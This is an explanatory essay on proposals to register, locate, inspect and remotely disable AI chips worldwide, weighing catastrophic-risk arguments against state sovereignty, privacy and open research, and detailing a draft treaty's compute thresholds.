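# Global Tracking and Auditing of AI Chips: Catastrophic Risk, State Sovereignty and Open Inquiry

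## AI chips and the argument for monitoring them worldwide

Global tracking and auditing of AI chips is a proposed system in which an outside authority would register the processors that train and run the largest AI models, check where they are, and inspect what they compute. Its supporters fear that someone will build an AI system that could cause a catastrophe (human extinction, mass death, or a permanent loss of human control), and they want to make it impossible to do so in secret. No such worldwide system exists. The closest existing measures are American export controls, which already apply in other countries. Two draft treaties would go much further.

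Much of the controversy is political. Inspecting every large data centre means entering other states' territory, and some versions of the plan would also restrict what scientists may publish. The main argument for the plan is that people can later undo these political harms, unlike a catastrophe.

### What a frontier training run takes

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic used to train and run large AI models. It does this work tens to thousands of times faster than an ordinary computer's processor, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a set of draft policy measures that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The standard example is Nvidia's H100, which costs around $30,000 and needs so much power and cooling that it belongs in a data centre. Monitoring would not target laptops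 or phones.

Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips, and the designs differ in speed, so the number of chips can be a misleading measure of total computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's hardware, converts chip counts into "H100-equivalents". Its *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each is specified to perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100.

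Training a model means running huge quantities of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs improve. All of this is arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, which Our World in Data defines as a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is a matter of multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip sustains × seconds of running time

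Epoch AI estimates, for example, that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 chips working for a little over 100 days. It puts the total computation at about 5×10^26 FLOP, a 5 followed by 26 zeros, which means each chip averaged about 560 trillion operations a second. The run used about 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million. These numbers rest largely on vague public statements by xAI, so they could be far off.

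Training a frontier model still takes roughly 100,000 chips. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which began reaching customers in September 2026, took about 100,000 newer, faster Nvidia chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on around 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days. An Epoch researcher told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4, would take at least 200,000 chips.

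Many capable models need far less computing power. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model, pre-trained on about 8,000 chips, that the company considers competitive with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on many tests. The model uses 35 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 33.6 trillion tokens (fragments of words) before the reinforcement learning that taught it to reason. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, this pre-training took roughly 7×10^24 FLOP, about a seventieth of the figure for Grok 4. Including the reinforcement learning would narrow the gap somewhat. Still, anyone who proposes to catch dangerous AI by looking for very large chip clusters has to explain why the danger will come from 100,000-chip runs and not from 8,000-chip ones.

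Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. Epoch AI had no model above 10^26 FLOP in its dataset before Grok 3 in February 2025, and it extrapolates that there will be around 30 by the start of 2027.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the world's stock tripled that year. The five best-resourced AI developers probably had access to less than half of what was running. Grok 4's 100,000 H100s would be 0.5% of the chips sold. Epoch's sales estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so they could miss a secret project of that size, which would be far smaller than the margin of error. This is a decent argument for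 recording chips by serial number in a registry instead of estimating their number from financial reports.

Ownership of AI compute is concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) found that the United States accounted for about 75 per cent of the performance in their dataset and China for 15 per cent, so most of what an international inspector would want to see is in the United States.

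### Why chips are the proposed point of control

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) singles out compute as the one to govern. Its nineteen authors come from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutes, and they credit Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as a forerunner. Their case depends on four properties of chips.

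Outsiders can detect large clusters of AI chips. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, so 100,000 would draw more than 125. Facilities on that scale need industrial power connections and buildings that satellites can see. A government could build one inside a mountain, but it would still need to supply the electricity. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that running 10,000 advanced chips on diesel generators would take about one tanker of fuel a day, and 200,000 chips would take twenty. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, accepting that some sites could be underground or inside other industrial plants, and that training spread over many smaller sites would be harder to spot. Finding a data centre also doesn't show what its chips are doing, since most large data centres do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

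The owner of an AI chip can deny others access to it by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply, and while one person is using it, nobody else can. By contrast, once a researcher has published an algorithm, anybody can copy it for free. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the American government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

Regulators can count AI chips and measure each chip's speed, memory and connections to other chips. From this they can estimate how large a model a given cluster could train. They have no comparable way to measure the talent in a research group.

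Very few firms supply AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the graphics processors in data centres. Sastry and colleagues put its share at over 90 per cent, excluding the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. In 2020, TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. Each machine is the size of a school bus and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* guesses that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate this supply chain.

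Sastry and colleagues grade compute against the alternatives as follows. The grades are their judgement, not measurements.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

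Control over compute works best before and during training, which explains much of the urgency (see the bottom row). After a developer releases a model's parameters, or a thief steals them, copies can run on a modest number of chips almost anywhere.

The concentrated supply chain mainly helps track new chips. An authority with access to TSMC and Nvidia could record every chip as it left the factory, but millions are already in use, and someone would have to find them.

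None of this shows that governments should regulate AI through chips. Sastry and colleagues include an international chip registry among a dozen possible policies, but they disagree among themselves about which, if any, would be desirable. They warn of lost privacy, leaked commercial secrets and concentrated power. They also warn that better algorithms will let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips.

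Because of that last problem, a regime that monitors chips may also have to slow AI research, or its thresholds will become useless. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* expresses confidence in detection only if cutting-edge models continue to need more than 100,000 chips. To keep the number that high, it suggests making it illegal to publish certain AI research, or requiring an export licence to share it.

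### Sovereignty and open inquiry

Monitoring AI chips worldwide can conflict with two commitments of liberal politics. The first is sovereignty, a state's right to govern its territory without outside interference that it has not accepted. Liberals value it because citizens can vote out their own government but not a foreign inspectorate. A state may consent to inspection by treaty. The conflict is harder to resolve when a state refuses, or when a chip can be controlled from abroad regardless of what its host country has agreed to.

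Open inquiry is the freedom to choose research questions, pursue them, and publish and share the results. It matters to researchers, and it protects everyone else against official error because outsiders can check published work. Outsiders also need to be able to check the claim that advanced AI is dangerous. Secrecy rules that keep dangerous methods from spreading could also hide evidence that the rules are unnecessary or too weak.

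### The argument in four premises

The case for overriding these commitments comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Uncontrolled AI development carries a real chance of irreversible catastrophe.
2. Worldwide monitoring of AI chips would cut that chance substantially, and nothing less intrusive would do as well.
3. The costs to sovereignty and open inquiry are political and reversible.
4. Preventing irreversible harm takes priority over avoiding reversible costs.

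Therefore, intrusive monitoring is justified.

Barnett and Scher argue for monitoring AI chips worldwide in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), written on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI. Supporters of light-touch regulation reject the proposal, as do advocates of an American national project, who would rather the United States win the AI race than regulate it jointly with other countries. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield accept only a mild version in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), limited to very large concentrations of compute, with privacy protections, judicial review and regular revision.

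Premise 1 is weaker than what its strongest defenders believe. Barnett and Scher think catastrophe is *likely* on the present course, mainly because companies are trying to build superintelligence (an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) without knowing how to control it. They also worry about terrorists with AI-designed weapons, war between great powers, and permanent dictatorship. A reader who thinks these fears are exaggerated and puts the chance of disaster at a few per cent can still accept premise 1. The estimate matters later, in deciding how much intrusion the danger can justify.

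Of the two claims in Premise 2, the claim that no milder measure would be enough is more open to challenge. Barnett and Scher want an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt frontier AI development everywhere if governments decide to. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has a similar aim. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes legal caps of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 FLOP per second on running a model. He argues that this would not take intrusive surveillance, because there are so few suppliers that a handful of large companies could verify compliance without anyone needing to see a user's data or models.

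If Aguirre is right, premise 2 is false as it stands, because a less intrusive scheme would be enough. But that depends on what counts as intrusive, since a scheme that intrudes little on privacy can still intrude heavily on sovereignty. His chips could stop working when a "governor" withheld permission, and a government might well prefer a visit from an inspector to a remote switch that someone else controls.

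Premise 3 is a factual claim about institutions, and even its defenders hedge it. Barnett and Scher grade each of their scenarios for the risk of bad "lock-in", a political arrangement that those who live under it can no longer undo. They rate their preferred option, the global halt, as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but medium-risk for lock-in, the same grade they give light-touch regulation. If the monitoring regime could become permanent, both sides risk irreversible harm, and premise 4 is not enough to decide between them. That would require comparing how bad and how likely each outcome is.

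Premise 4 is a moral rule that closely resembles the reasoning in Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis. Heim and colleagues hold a modest form of it. They note that governments usually punish harm after the fact, but that prevention makes sense where the harm is so large that nobody could pay for it afterwards. As an absolute rule, the premise is far too strong, because it would treat a one-in-a-billion chance of permanent harm as worse than twenty years of censorship that eventually ended. A usable version has to specify how probable the catastrophe must be, and how far monitoring must reduce that probability, before prevention takes priority.

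## How chips are tracked and audited, and what each method reveals

The method of monitoring determines how far it could reduce the danger and how much sovereignty and privacy would be lost. A government gains little power over anyone from a list of chip owners, but a great deal from being able to examine every large computation or stop a chip on another continent.

Proposals draw on five methods, listed here roughly from least to most intrusive: registration and customer checks, location verification, on-site inspection, workload verification (checking what chips have been computing) and remote disabling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the engineering readiness of twenty mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) covers only what the United States could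 have working within about a year to enforce its export controls. The grades below, Ansari's for readiness and Avellar and Grunewald's for effectiveness, are expert judgements, not test results.

| Method | What the monitor learns | Readiness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and customer checks | Who bought which chips, and for what stated purpose | Near-term | Medium (customer checks) |
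| Location verification by timed signals | The rough area where a chip is running | Near-term | High |
| On-site inspection | Which chips a site holds | Deployable now | High |
| Workload verification | What the chips have been computing | Needs research | Not graded |
| Remote disabling | Nothing beyond the chip's identity | Needs research | Not graded |

Avellar and Grunewald were considering smugglers, so "high" doesn't mean that a method would hold up against a determined government. In Ansari's grading, the methods that a treaty would need most are the least developed.

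### Registration and customer checks

A chip registry would record every change of owner, from the factory until someone scraps the chip. Customer checks, which banks call "know your customer" rules, require a seller to establish who is buying, who controls the buyer's company and what the chips are for.

Exporters already make basic checks on buyers. Avellar and Grunewald want them to add software that searches corporate filings for hidden ties between a buyer and a banned organisation. This helps before a sale but doesn't show where the chips go afterwards. Many chips pass from Nvidia to a server builder, then a distributor, then a reseller. There are few big distributors but many small resellers, so the records are likely to be worst at the end of the chain, where a diverted chip would leave it.

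Many users of AI chips rent them from cloud companies, whose billing records already show how many chips each customer used, of what type and for how long. Ansari rates these records as usable today. A cloud company could add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total nears a legal limit, without opening the customer's files. A customer who split a job among several companies would escape notice unless those companies compared records, which would also spread innocent customers' names around the industry.

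The authority that runs a registry learns who owns how much computing power, but not what anyone does with it. A repressive government could still use the registry to refuse chips to a university or company it disliked, and a foreign enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think the risk of targeting is manageable. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

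### Location verification

GPS is poorly suited to locating AI chips because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The leading alternative uses timing. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), accepts that timing is much less precise than GPS but argues that it is harder to fake and precise enough to enforce export controls.

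The test begins when a server at a known place, a "landmark", sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built into it, and sends it back. The signature is a form of attestation, a cryptographic statement of the chip's identity. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The server checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took, which puts a limit on the distance:

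maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. They have to go out and come back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most about 100 km of distance. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, it must be within about 500 km of that server. It can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds.

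Radio signals travel faster than signals in ordinary fibre, at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, which is about 300,000 km a second. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in the calculation because no signal can travel faster. Each millisecond of round-trip time then allows about 150 km, which puts the Singapore chip within 750 km. Even at that speed, a reply from Hainan would take more than 13 milliseconds. A chip is usually much closer than the limit suggests, because routers, indirect cables and the chip's own processing all add delay.

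A quick reply rules out distant locations, but a slow one proves very little, because a congested network or a deliberate delay could also slow a reply from nearby. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) states formally that whoever controls the machine can lengthen the measured time but can't shorten it below the physical minimum.

The same paper reports a trial on two Nvidia chips. With 167 landmarks, the method placed an older V100 within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all eleven decoys. It located a newer B200 to within 44 km. The method was more accurate where more landmarks were nearby. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That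 is enough to distinguish Singapore from Hainan, but perhaps not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait, which is a problem if a licence covers only one of the two countries.

Locating chips with timed signals is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers, which matches Transformer's figures of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who worked on CSET's comparison of five ways to locate a chip. Only visits and timed signals met the team's standards for verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and visits never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise still thinks that timing has serious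 limitations and that visits are useful for following up a suspicious result.

A chip can reply only when someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so timing reveals nothing about chips in a warehouse or on a ship. Timing also can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it was running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

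The result also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that anyone who extracted the key could misrepresent the chip's location. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by characteristics of the hardware itself. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

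Whoever runs the landmarks learns a chip's identity, its rough location and that it was on, but doesn't need to see the data it processes. The bigger privacy risk comes from software that reports more than the test requires. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which gathers the locations of individual chips, began mainly as a tool for managing data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Monitoring data can leak. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found more than 12,000 chips, tied to nearly 300 organisations, through unprotected copies of a different Nvidia monitoring tool, as The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports. Anyone on the internet could see chip models and identifiers, and whether the chips were busy. A competitor could use this to guess when a company was training a new AI model.

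### On-site counting, seals and cameras

Inspectors can also visit data centres. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald describe, a data centre first submits its inventory and a map of its equipment racks. Inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample on site and photograph what they find. Serial numbers can be forged, so a stronger check is to switch a chip on and request a signed statement of its identity. Between visits, seals can show whether anyone has opened a rack, and cameras can show whether anyone has removed equipment.

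Site visits can miss smuggling if inspectors accept what they are shown. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server manufacturer Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators had already shipped the servers and showed inspectors non-working replicas with serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check credentials and confirm that the equipment works.

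There are cheaper substitutes for a visit. An auditor can direct staff around the building over a live video link, making unexpected requests so that nobody can prepare the footage, though AI-generated video makes this less reliable than it used to be. Another option is to pick a few serial numbers at random and require the owner to send those chips to an American embassy or similar office within a day or two. A chip secretly held in another country would probably arrive late or not at all. Operators already replace chips that fail, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, and Avellar and Grunewald expect random returns to add only a little to that work.

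Physical inspection is the most mature method for checking hardware after a sale. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin immediately if they had access to the buildings. But inspections require a lot of staff, and an inspector who comes to count chips may also learn a data centre's layout, security arrangements and perhaps which customers rent which racks. A dishonest inspector could pass this on to a rival company or an intelligence agency. A government could also harass a disfavoured operator with repeated surprise visits.

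### Workload verification

To find out whether chips spent the past month training a frontier model or forecasting the weather, a verifier needs evidence of the computation itself, and the developer needs assurance that the verifier won't steal its model. Baker and colleagues analyse how to meet both needs for projects that use thousands of chips over several months. Combining their proposals with those of Scher and Thiergart gives a procedure along these lines:

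1. The operator declares its chips and the large jobs that they ran. For a training run, the declaration includes the code, the data and the model's parameters, all in a protected form.
2. During training, the chips save snapshots of the parameters at intervals. They compute a hash of each snapshot, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and sign it. The hash commits the developer to a particular snapshot without revealing what is in it.
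3. The verifier chooses stretches of the run at random and repeats them. Starting from one snapshot, the declared code and data should produce the next.
4. The verifier adds up the chip-hours in all the confirmed jobs and compares the total with what the data centre's chips could have done. Any large gap might conceal a secret project.
5. Separate devices check the chips' own records. Network taps copy the data that passes between chips, while sensors measure physical signs of activity such as power use. Heavy power use during a supposedly idle period would need an explanation.

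Repeating a small sample of the logged work can be enough to catch a false log. If 5 per cent of the stretches in a log are false, and a repeat always exposes a false one, then 60 random checks will catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. But a repeat may not always expose a false stretch. The same calculation can give slightly different results each time, so the verifier has to allow some discrepancy, and a cheat might exploit that allowance. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

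The verifier also needs somewhere to repeat the computation, because the developer won't put its model on a rival's computers and the rival won't trust a result from the developer's. The proposed solution, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", is a small data centre that both sides have secured and that lets a lot of information in but only a little out, such as a verdict on compliance.

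Unless chip-hour accounting is very precise, an audit could rule out a secret frontier run and still miss a capable smaller model. A data centre with 10,000 chips has about 88 million chip-hours a year. If the verifier confirms how 96 per cent of them were used, 3.5 million remain unexplained. That is far too few to train another Grok 4 but, at the same average speed per chip, about enough to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1.

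Some techniques would avoid looking at code. One is to classify jobs by outward signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but in settings where nobody was trying to disguise the work. Another is to restrict how much data can flow in and out of each group of chips. Scher and Thiergart find this promising, and give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. These chips could run a model that answers users' questions, which takes little outside traffic, but they couldn't efficiently join thousands of others in a training run. Ansari is more doubtful, because researchers keep finding ways to train models across slow connections. He also considers such limits speculative if the chip itself has to enforce them.

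The feasibility studies agree that workload verification isn't ready for use on a hostile government. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research, though they thought an add-on secure processor that watches an existing chip might take less than two years to design and test. In 2025 Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every obstacle they identified, but still expected that determined states could get around the technical methods until much more research was done. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that these add-on devices still needed research, as did proofs that a training run happened as declared. Ansari also cites an estimate that circuits that count a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in 2026, the chips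 would be widespread between about 2031 and 2034.

People can supply evidence sooner, because collecting it doesn't require new chips. Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Nobody knows how effective these would be, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

A bad workload verification system could let the verifier steal a valuable model or read the data of a company's customers. Baker and colleagues observe that the same infrastructure could check compliance with many rules. A machine built to confirm that a model had passed a test for biological weapons risk could be given new instructions to confirm that the model had been trained to avoid criticising the government.

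### Remote disabling

The methods described so far only detect violations. Remote disabling would let an outside party stop a chip from working. In most designs, the chip needs a cryptographic licence that expires after a set period, and it slows down or shuts off if no renewal arrives, so nobody has to send a "stop" command.

Ansari describes two versions of remote disabling. In a RAND proposal called offline licensing, a chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence runs out. James Petrie, a computer security researcher, has designed a system in which thousands of tiny circuits each control a piece of the chip's essential logic and stop it unless they receive permission to continue. Ten thousand such circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, so space isn't a serious obstacle. The hard part is securing them against an owner who has the chip in a laboratory.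 Ansari classes remote disabling as needing technical research and as politically speculative.

The licence issuer doesn't need to know anything about what a chip is computing, so remote disabling can preserve near-perfect privacy. But it is also the method most open to abuse. A government could threaten to shut down a foreign country's data centres in a trade dispute, and a hacker who broke into the licensing system might be able to shut them down too. Even an accidental failure could stop chips that hospitals or banks relied on.

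Sharing control would reduce some of these dangers, but requiring unanimity would give every government a veto. Any one of them could shut down everybody's chips if renewals needed unanimous approval, or protect a violator if shutdowns did. Petrie and colleagues have suggested approval by all or a majority of a chosen group of states, but nobody has worked out the arrangement in detail.

Location checks don't require any of this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* notes that the American bill of the same name, which would mandate these checks, says it may not be read as requiring a kill switch. But a chip with location checks could also be designed to stop working in the wrong place, so countries that buy American chips have some reason to worry that a later law might require this.

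### Does policing chips mean watching their users?

Supporters of chip controls often compare AI chips with uranium, which governments have monitored for decades, but some critics argue that the comparison fails on privacy. Uranium in bulk has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and an inspector who confirms that a country's uranium went into power stations has no reason to ask what people did with the electricity. The same AI chip can help to design a drug, translate a novel or train a dangerous model, so an authority that wants to stop only the last of these has to know what users are doing. These critics say that no known technique can identify the dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy.

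Scott Alexander makes the opposite case in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, where he defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. The plan would require chip factories, corporate buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections. The United States already imposes similar rules on makers and sellers of controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. He grants that these rules cause a lot of irritation and occasional shortages, but says they haven't led to tyranny. He expects the burden of chip rules to fall on large companies, not on ordinary computer users.

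The medicine analogy works for registration, but it is less reassuring than Alexander intends. Pharmacies do monitor users closely, entering each customer's purchases in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The equivalent for chips would be a government record of everyone who rents one from a cloud company. A registry that covered only the owners of large clusters would be much less intrusive. The uranium objection is weak here, since recording who owns a chip doesn't require knowing what the chip is doing.

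Location checks and on-site counts also reveal little about users. Inspectors can count and seal chips, as they do nuclear material, without reading any data, so on this point the uranium comparison is better than its critics allow. The medicine analogy fits on-site counts, since inspectors can check stock at a data centre much as drug inspectors do at a pharmacy, but it doesn't fit timed signals, because pills don't transmit their location after they are sold.

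The critics' objection is strongest against workload verification. An inspector can measure a sample of uranium to find out whether it is weapons grade, but no comparable measurement of a chip shows that it has trained a dangerous model, so the verifier has to examine the computation. This scrutiny extends beyond AI developers because chip-hour accounting covers everything that a large cluster did, whereas drug regulators don't have to account for how patients used every pill. Baker and colleagues include the everyday running of AI models, and even work unrelated to AI, among the uses that a verifier might have to confirm. If a hospital rents part of a cluster to analyse scans, its jobs are part of the total.

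Plan A requires verifiable code only from data centres that train AI, but a data centre that claims not to train AI would have to prove it somehow. A size threshold would exempt small users, though perhaps not permanently. Scher and Thiergart warn that an agreement to ban large training runs would encourage cheats to spread their work over many sites of around 5,000 chips, and that governments might then have to monitor fairly small data centres as well.

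Alexander also argues that people have already lost much of this privacy. Banks know what their customers buy, and OpenAI staff review some worrying conversations and debate whether to tell the police. Plan A would require consumer AI services to retain no user data, so in that respect users would have more privacy than they do now. The argument is a good reason not to exaggerate how much privacy people would lose, but it won't persuade someone who also objects to existing surveillance, or who would mind more if the observer were a foreign government.

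Neither analogy covers remote disabling. Nuclear inspectors can't switch off a country's reactors from abroad, and drug regulators can't neutralise the pills in somebody's cupboard. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in a data centre at any time. Alexander mentions this when he describes the plan, but leaves it out of his closing list of ways the plan would limit freedom. He is right that it isn't surveillance, but it is a large transfer of power, and some critics fear that whoever held such power could use it to entrench authoritarian rule.

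Privacy-preserving verification would settle part of this dispute. If a jointly secured data centre could check a training run and release only "compliant" or "not compliant", a verifier could police a general-purpose technology without reading its users' data, and the uranium objection would be much weaker against workload checks. Limits on the connections between chips might do the same more crudely, if they still worked as distributed training improved. Neither method would settle who writes the rules or who can disable chips that fail the check. Ansari doubts that privacy and verification can ever be fully compatible.

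The methods that protect privacy aren't ready yet. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments could make up for missing technology with greater access, such as more inspections or temporary permission to read code. A regime set up in a hurry would therefore probably intrude on users more than one that waited for the research.

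## Two proposed treaties in detail

Two proposals describe a whole regime, not just individual monitoring methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The treaty would stop AI from becoming much more capable, possibly for decades. *AI 2040*, better known by its subtitle, Plan A, is a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In it, the United States and China let AI advance under joint supervision and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

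Both proposals had predecessors. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, an international project that would replace the race to build advanced AI. In 2025 Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a worldwide compute regime that would act as a "pause button" until the world was ready for superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre's legal caps on computation have a similar purpose.

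### The MIRI draft's limits on training

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They limit the amount of computation instead:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer has to report the training run in advance and let officials examine its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an official list.
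- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, though officials can make exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

A lower cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Many of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A treaty couldn't realistically stop people from using them, but it might prevent large modifications.

The 10^24 limit is very low by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute, and even the pre-training of Microsoft's much smaller MAI-Thinking-1 took about seven times the limit. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Companies could keep running those models, including the ones behind ChatGPT, but couldn't train larger successors. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows where the danger begins,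 and to leave room for better algorithms. They describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

### Which clusters count, and how fast they could break the rules

The draft requires governments to register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. However, a single server cabinet of Nvidia's newer chips can exceed the limit. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if they work together over a network.

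Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger site and use it remotely. A large data centre could stay where it was. Chip transfers, even within one country, would need 14 days' notice and official approval.

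The choice of 16 chips depends on how long it would take to train an illegal model on an unregistered cluster:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × maximum FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice. An H100's maximum is about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for AI training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s perform 6.4×10^15 FLOP per second, so they would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

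| Cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (ban) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years |
| 750 H100s | 9 hours | 39 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take only 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, assuming 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but runs about twice as fast on the chip. On either set of assumptions, someone with an unregistered cluster could easily train a model that required approval, but training one that was banned outright would take a long time.

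The 750-chip cluster, a harder case, would cost roughly $23 million and draw about one megawatt, excluding cooling. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Inspectors might therefore never find a hidden cluster of 750 chips, which could break the ban in less than six weeks.

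A breach of this size would be less alarming than it sounds, because the same 750 chips would need more than 50 years to match the computation that went into Grok 4. Scher and colleagues also set the ban below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms. This argument depends heavily on algorithms not improving much, since better ones could make models dangerous with less computation.

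### Why the draft restricts research

Historically, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five years, the total reduction would be a factor of 3^5, or 243. A training run of 10^24 FLOP could then produce a model that would take about 2.4×10^26 FLOP to train today, roughly half the estimated training computation for Grok 4. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

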